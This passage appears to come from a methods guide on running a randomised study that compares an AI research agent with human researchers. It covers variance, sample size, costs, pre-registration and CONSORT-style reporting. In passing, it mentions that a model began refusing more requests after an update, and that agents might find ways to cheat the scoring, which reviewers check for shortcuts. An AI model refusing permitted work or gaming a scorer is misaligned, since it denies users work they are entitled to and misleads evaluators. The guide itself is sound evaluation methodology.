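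People who know they have been denied AI may also change how hard they work. Some work harder to prove they don't need it, which makes the agent's lead look smaller. Others lose heart, which makes the lead look larger. The organisers can't prevent either reaction entirely, but they can pay both groups on the same terms, base any bonus on how people do within their own group, and log active working time. If people without AI stop after 28 hours on average and AI-assisted people work the full 40, the organisers should report that difference.

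The AI can also change during the study. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. In a three-month study, people who start late might use a different assistant from those who start early. A laboratory testing its own agent can easily avoid this by freezing one version for all three arms that use it, but an outside evaluator would need the developer's agreement to do so.

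### How precise the result would be

The uncertainty in the agent's measured lead has three sources. The lead differs between tasks, people attempting the same task get different scores, and so do separate runs of the agent. The standard error combines them:

standard error = √(task variance/T + human variance/(T × people per task) + agent variance/(T × runs per task))

T is the number of tasks. Task variance is the variance of the agent's true lead across tasks. It excludes differences in difficulty that affect the agent and the humans equally.

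Suppose the standard deviations are 0.3 for tasks, 0.4 for people and 0.2 for the agent's runs. With eight tasks, three people per task and six runs per task,

standard error = √(0.09/8 + 0.16/24 + 0.04/48) = √(0.0113 + 0.0067 + 0.0008) = 0.137

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, or ±0.27. This is too narrow because the study estimates the spread between tasks from only eight of them. The usual correction replaces 1.96 with a value from the t distribution, which is 2.36 for eight tasks and 2.07 for 24.

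| Tasks | People per task | Pay for one human arm | 95% interval | Interval corrected for few tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | $144,000 | ±0.27 | ±0.32 |
| 8 | 10 | $480,000 | ±0.23 | ±0.28 |
| 24 | 1 | $144,000 | ±0.20 | ±0.21 |
| 24 | 3 | $432,000 | ±0.15 | ±0.16 |

Adding tasks narrows the interval much more than adding people. Going from three people per task to ten adds $336,000 in pay and barely narrows the interval. Even with an unlimited number of people, eight tasks would leave it at ±0.26. Spreading the original 24 people over 24 tasks narrows it to ±0.21 without increasing total pay. The laboratory could spend $21,000 on creating each of the 16 extra tasks before they cost as much as the extra people.

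If only one person does each task and the agent wins a task by a wide margin, nobody can tell whether the task suits agents or the person had a bad week. The study also can't measure how much researchers differ from one another, which the designers of the next study would need to know. Two people per task would be a reasonable compromise.

The formula assumes that a different person makes every attempt. If the same three people did all eight tasks, and the differences between people came entirely from general ability, the human term would be 0.16/3 instead of 0.16/24. The interval would then be at least ±0.50. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared reproducing research papers by hand and with an agent, in a trial with 20 papers but only five people. It lists this among the limits on how far its findings apply to other researchers.

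Evaluators often overlook the uncertainty in human baselines. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends that human baselines "should themselves be statistically robust".

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter standard of evidence than most studies use. For new claims about what AI causes, it recommends p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were really none. It also recommends planning for a modest effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, a simple two-group trial needs

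people per group = 2 × (2.81 + 0.84)² / effect²

which is 166 people for an effect of 0.4 and 296 for 0.3. At $6,000 each, the two human arms would cost between $2 million and $3.6 million in pay. Few trials are this large. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants, which is enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.7 by this standard. A laboratory that can't afford hundreds of researchers can still run the study, but it should describe a result with p between 0.005 and 0.05 as suggestive.

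### Reading an invented result

Suppose the average scores are 0.62 for people alone, 0.85 for AI-assisted people, 0.95 for the agent at equal compute and 1.05 for the agent at equal money. The intervals below are based on three people per task, six agent runs per task at equal compute and three at equal money, with the same spreads as before.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval with 8 tasks | 95% interval with 24 tasks |
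|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at equal compute minus people alone | 0.33 | 0.01 to 0.65 | 0.17 to 0.49 |
| Agent at equal money minus AI-assisted people | 0.20 | −0.13 to 0.53 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| AI-assisted people minus people alone | 0.23 | −0.14 to 0.60 | 0.04 to 0.42 |
| Agent at equal compute minus AI-assisted people | 0.10 | −0.22 to 0.42 | −0.06 to 0.26 |

The main claim passes with 24 tasks because the whole interval is above 0.1. The same averages from eight tasks don't support it, because the agent is probably ahead but its lead could be as small as 0.01.

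Even the larger study doesn't show that the agent beats researchers as they now work, with AI assistance. Its lead over them could be zero at equal compute. At equal money, the agent is probably ahead, but perhaps by less than the margin. A headline that the agent "outperforms researchers" would therefore need the words "working without AI".

### The cost, and a cheaper version

With eight tasks and three people per task, a human arm has 24 attempts of 40 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $144,000 in pay. Adding processors and tokens gives the cost of the whole study:

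| Arm | Attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 24 | $146,880 |
| AI-assisted people | 24 | $152,640 |
| Agent at equal compute | 48 | $22,560 |
| Agent at equal money | 24 | $152,640 |
| Total | 120 | $474,720 |

This leaves out recruitment, creating the tasks and reviewing the code. The equal-money arm costs as much as a human arm by design, so it gets three runs per task instead of six. That saves another $152,640 and widens its interval only from ±0.32 to ±0.33.

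A group with much less money could run a smaller version, though each saving would rule out some claims. It could keep only people alone and the agent at equal compute, use 12 tasks with one person each, and cut each attempt to 16 working hours and 16 H100 hours. Human pay would fall to 12 × 16 × $150 = $28,800. If scores vary as much as in the longer attempts, the interval stays at ±0.32, as with eight tasks and three people each, because the extra tasks make up for having fewer people per task.

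| Saving | Claims the study can no longer support |
|---|---|
| No AI-assisted people | The agent beats researchers as they now work, or researchers add nothing to it |
| No agent at equal money | The agent is the better buy |
| 16 hours instead of 40 | The agent stays ahead when people have a full week |
| One person per task | The agent is better at a particular task, or beats the best researchers |

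The cheaper study could support the claim that the agent achieves more with 16 H100 hours than experienced researchers do without AI. The agent would need a measured lead of at least 0.42 to pass the margin, so the study suits a group that expects a large difference.

### What to register and report

The organisers should write a pre-analysis plan, which EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Pre-Analysis Plans* describes as a document that sets out a study's design and analysis before the analysis begins. Researchers usually register these plans on an independent website so readers can compare them with the published studies.

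No single set of rules covers a study with both people and agents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes tests of agents and trials of AI assistance from its guide. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed 52 studies of good practice in AI evaluation but left out agent testing because that field was too new. The organisers can use the checklist by Wei and colleagues for the human baseline.

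RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers both benchmarks and trials of AI assistance. It divides an evaluation into four stages, which also suit this study.

| Stage | What the organisers do |
|---|---|
| Design | Register the estimand, the margin of 0.1, the main comparison, the four ledgers, the numbers of tasks, people and runs, and the rule for attempts that end early |
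| Implementation | Try every task on people who will not take part; freeze the agent, its software and the scoring program |
| Execution | Log hours, processor use, tokens and scored attempts; record every change of plan with its date and reason |
| Documentation | Publish the results of all four arms, the ledgers of actual use and the score of every attempt |

An agent can also help with the pilot. A practitioner suggested to Paskov and colleagues that agents could test a study cheaply and expose badly built tasks or ways to cheat the scoring. The pilot should still include people, since an agent won't notice if the instructions confuse a human reader.

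The plan should also name the people who will review the winning code for shortcuts, and keep them from knowing whose code it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring how well such reviewers agree and setting a minimum in advance. It also recommends disclosing when an AI company has supported a test of its own product, as one has here. These guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies.

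The best model for the final report is *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a 30-item checklist for reporting randomised medical trials. It covers what a report should contain, not how to design a trial. Medical journals have used earlier versions since 1996. A review of 16,604 trials found that 25 of 27 items were reported more completely in journals that endorsed CONSORT, although this doesn't prove that the checklist caused the difference.

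Several checklist items matter particularly for this study. One covers how the treatment and the comparator were actually delivered, which here means the hours people worked and the tokens the agent used. Another covers other care that patients received, and the equivalent here is any AI that people used against the rules. A flow diagram shows how many people entered each group, dropped out and reached the final analysis. The laboratory should also draw one for the agent, including runs that crashed and runs in which the agent refused the task. Hopewell and colleagues wrote the main checklist with two-group trials in mind, so a study with four arms also needs the extension for multi-arm trials.

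Publishing the score of every attempt lets others redo the analysis. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original figure.

The same guidelines include a template for stating a result, which covers the people and tasks, the size of the effect, its interval, the comparison and the limits. For the main comparison, the laboratory could write: "On 24 tasks of improving small language models, this version of the agent scored 0.33 higher (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.49) than researchers with at least three years' experience who worked for 40 hours without AI. Each attempt had 40 H100 hours." It should use the word "caused" only for the difference between the two human arms, where it randomized the assignment.
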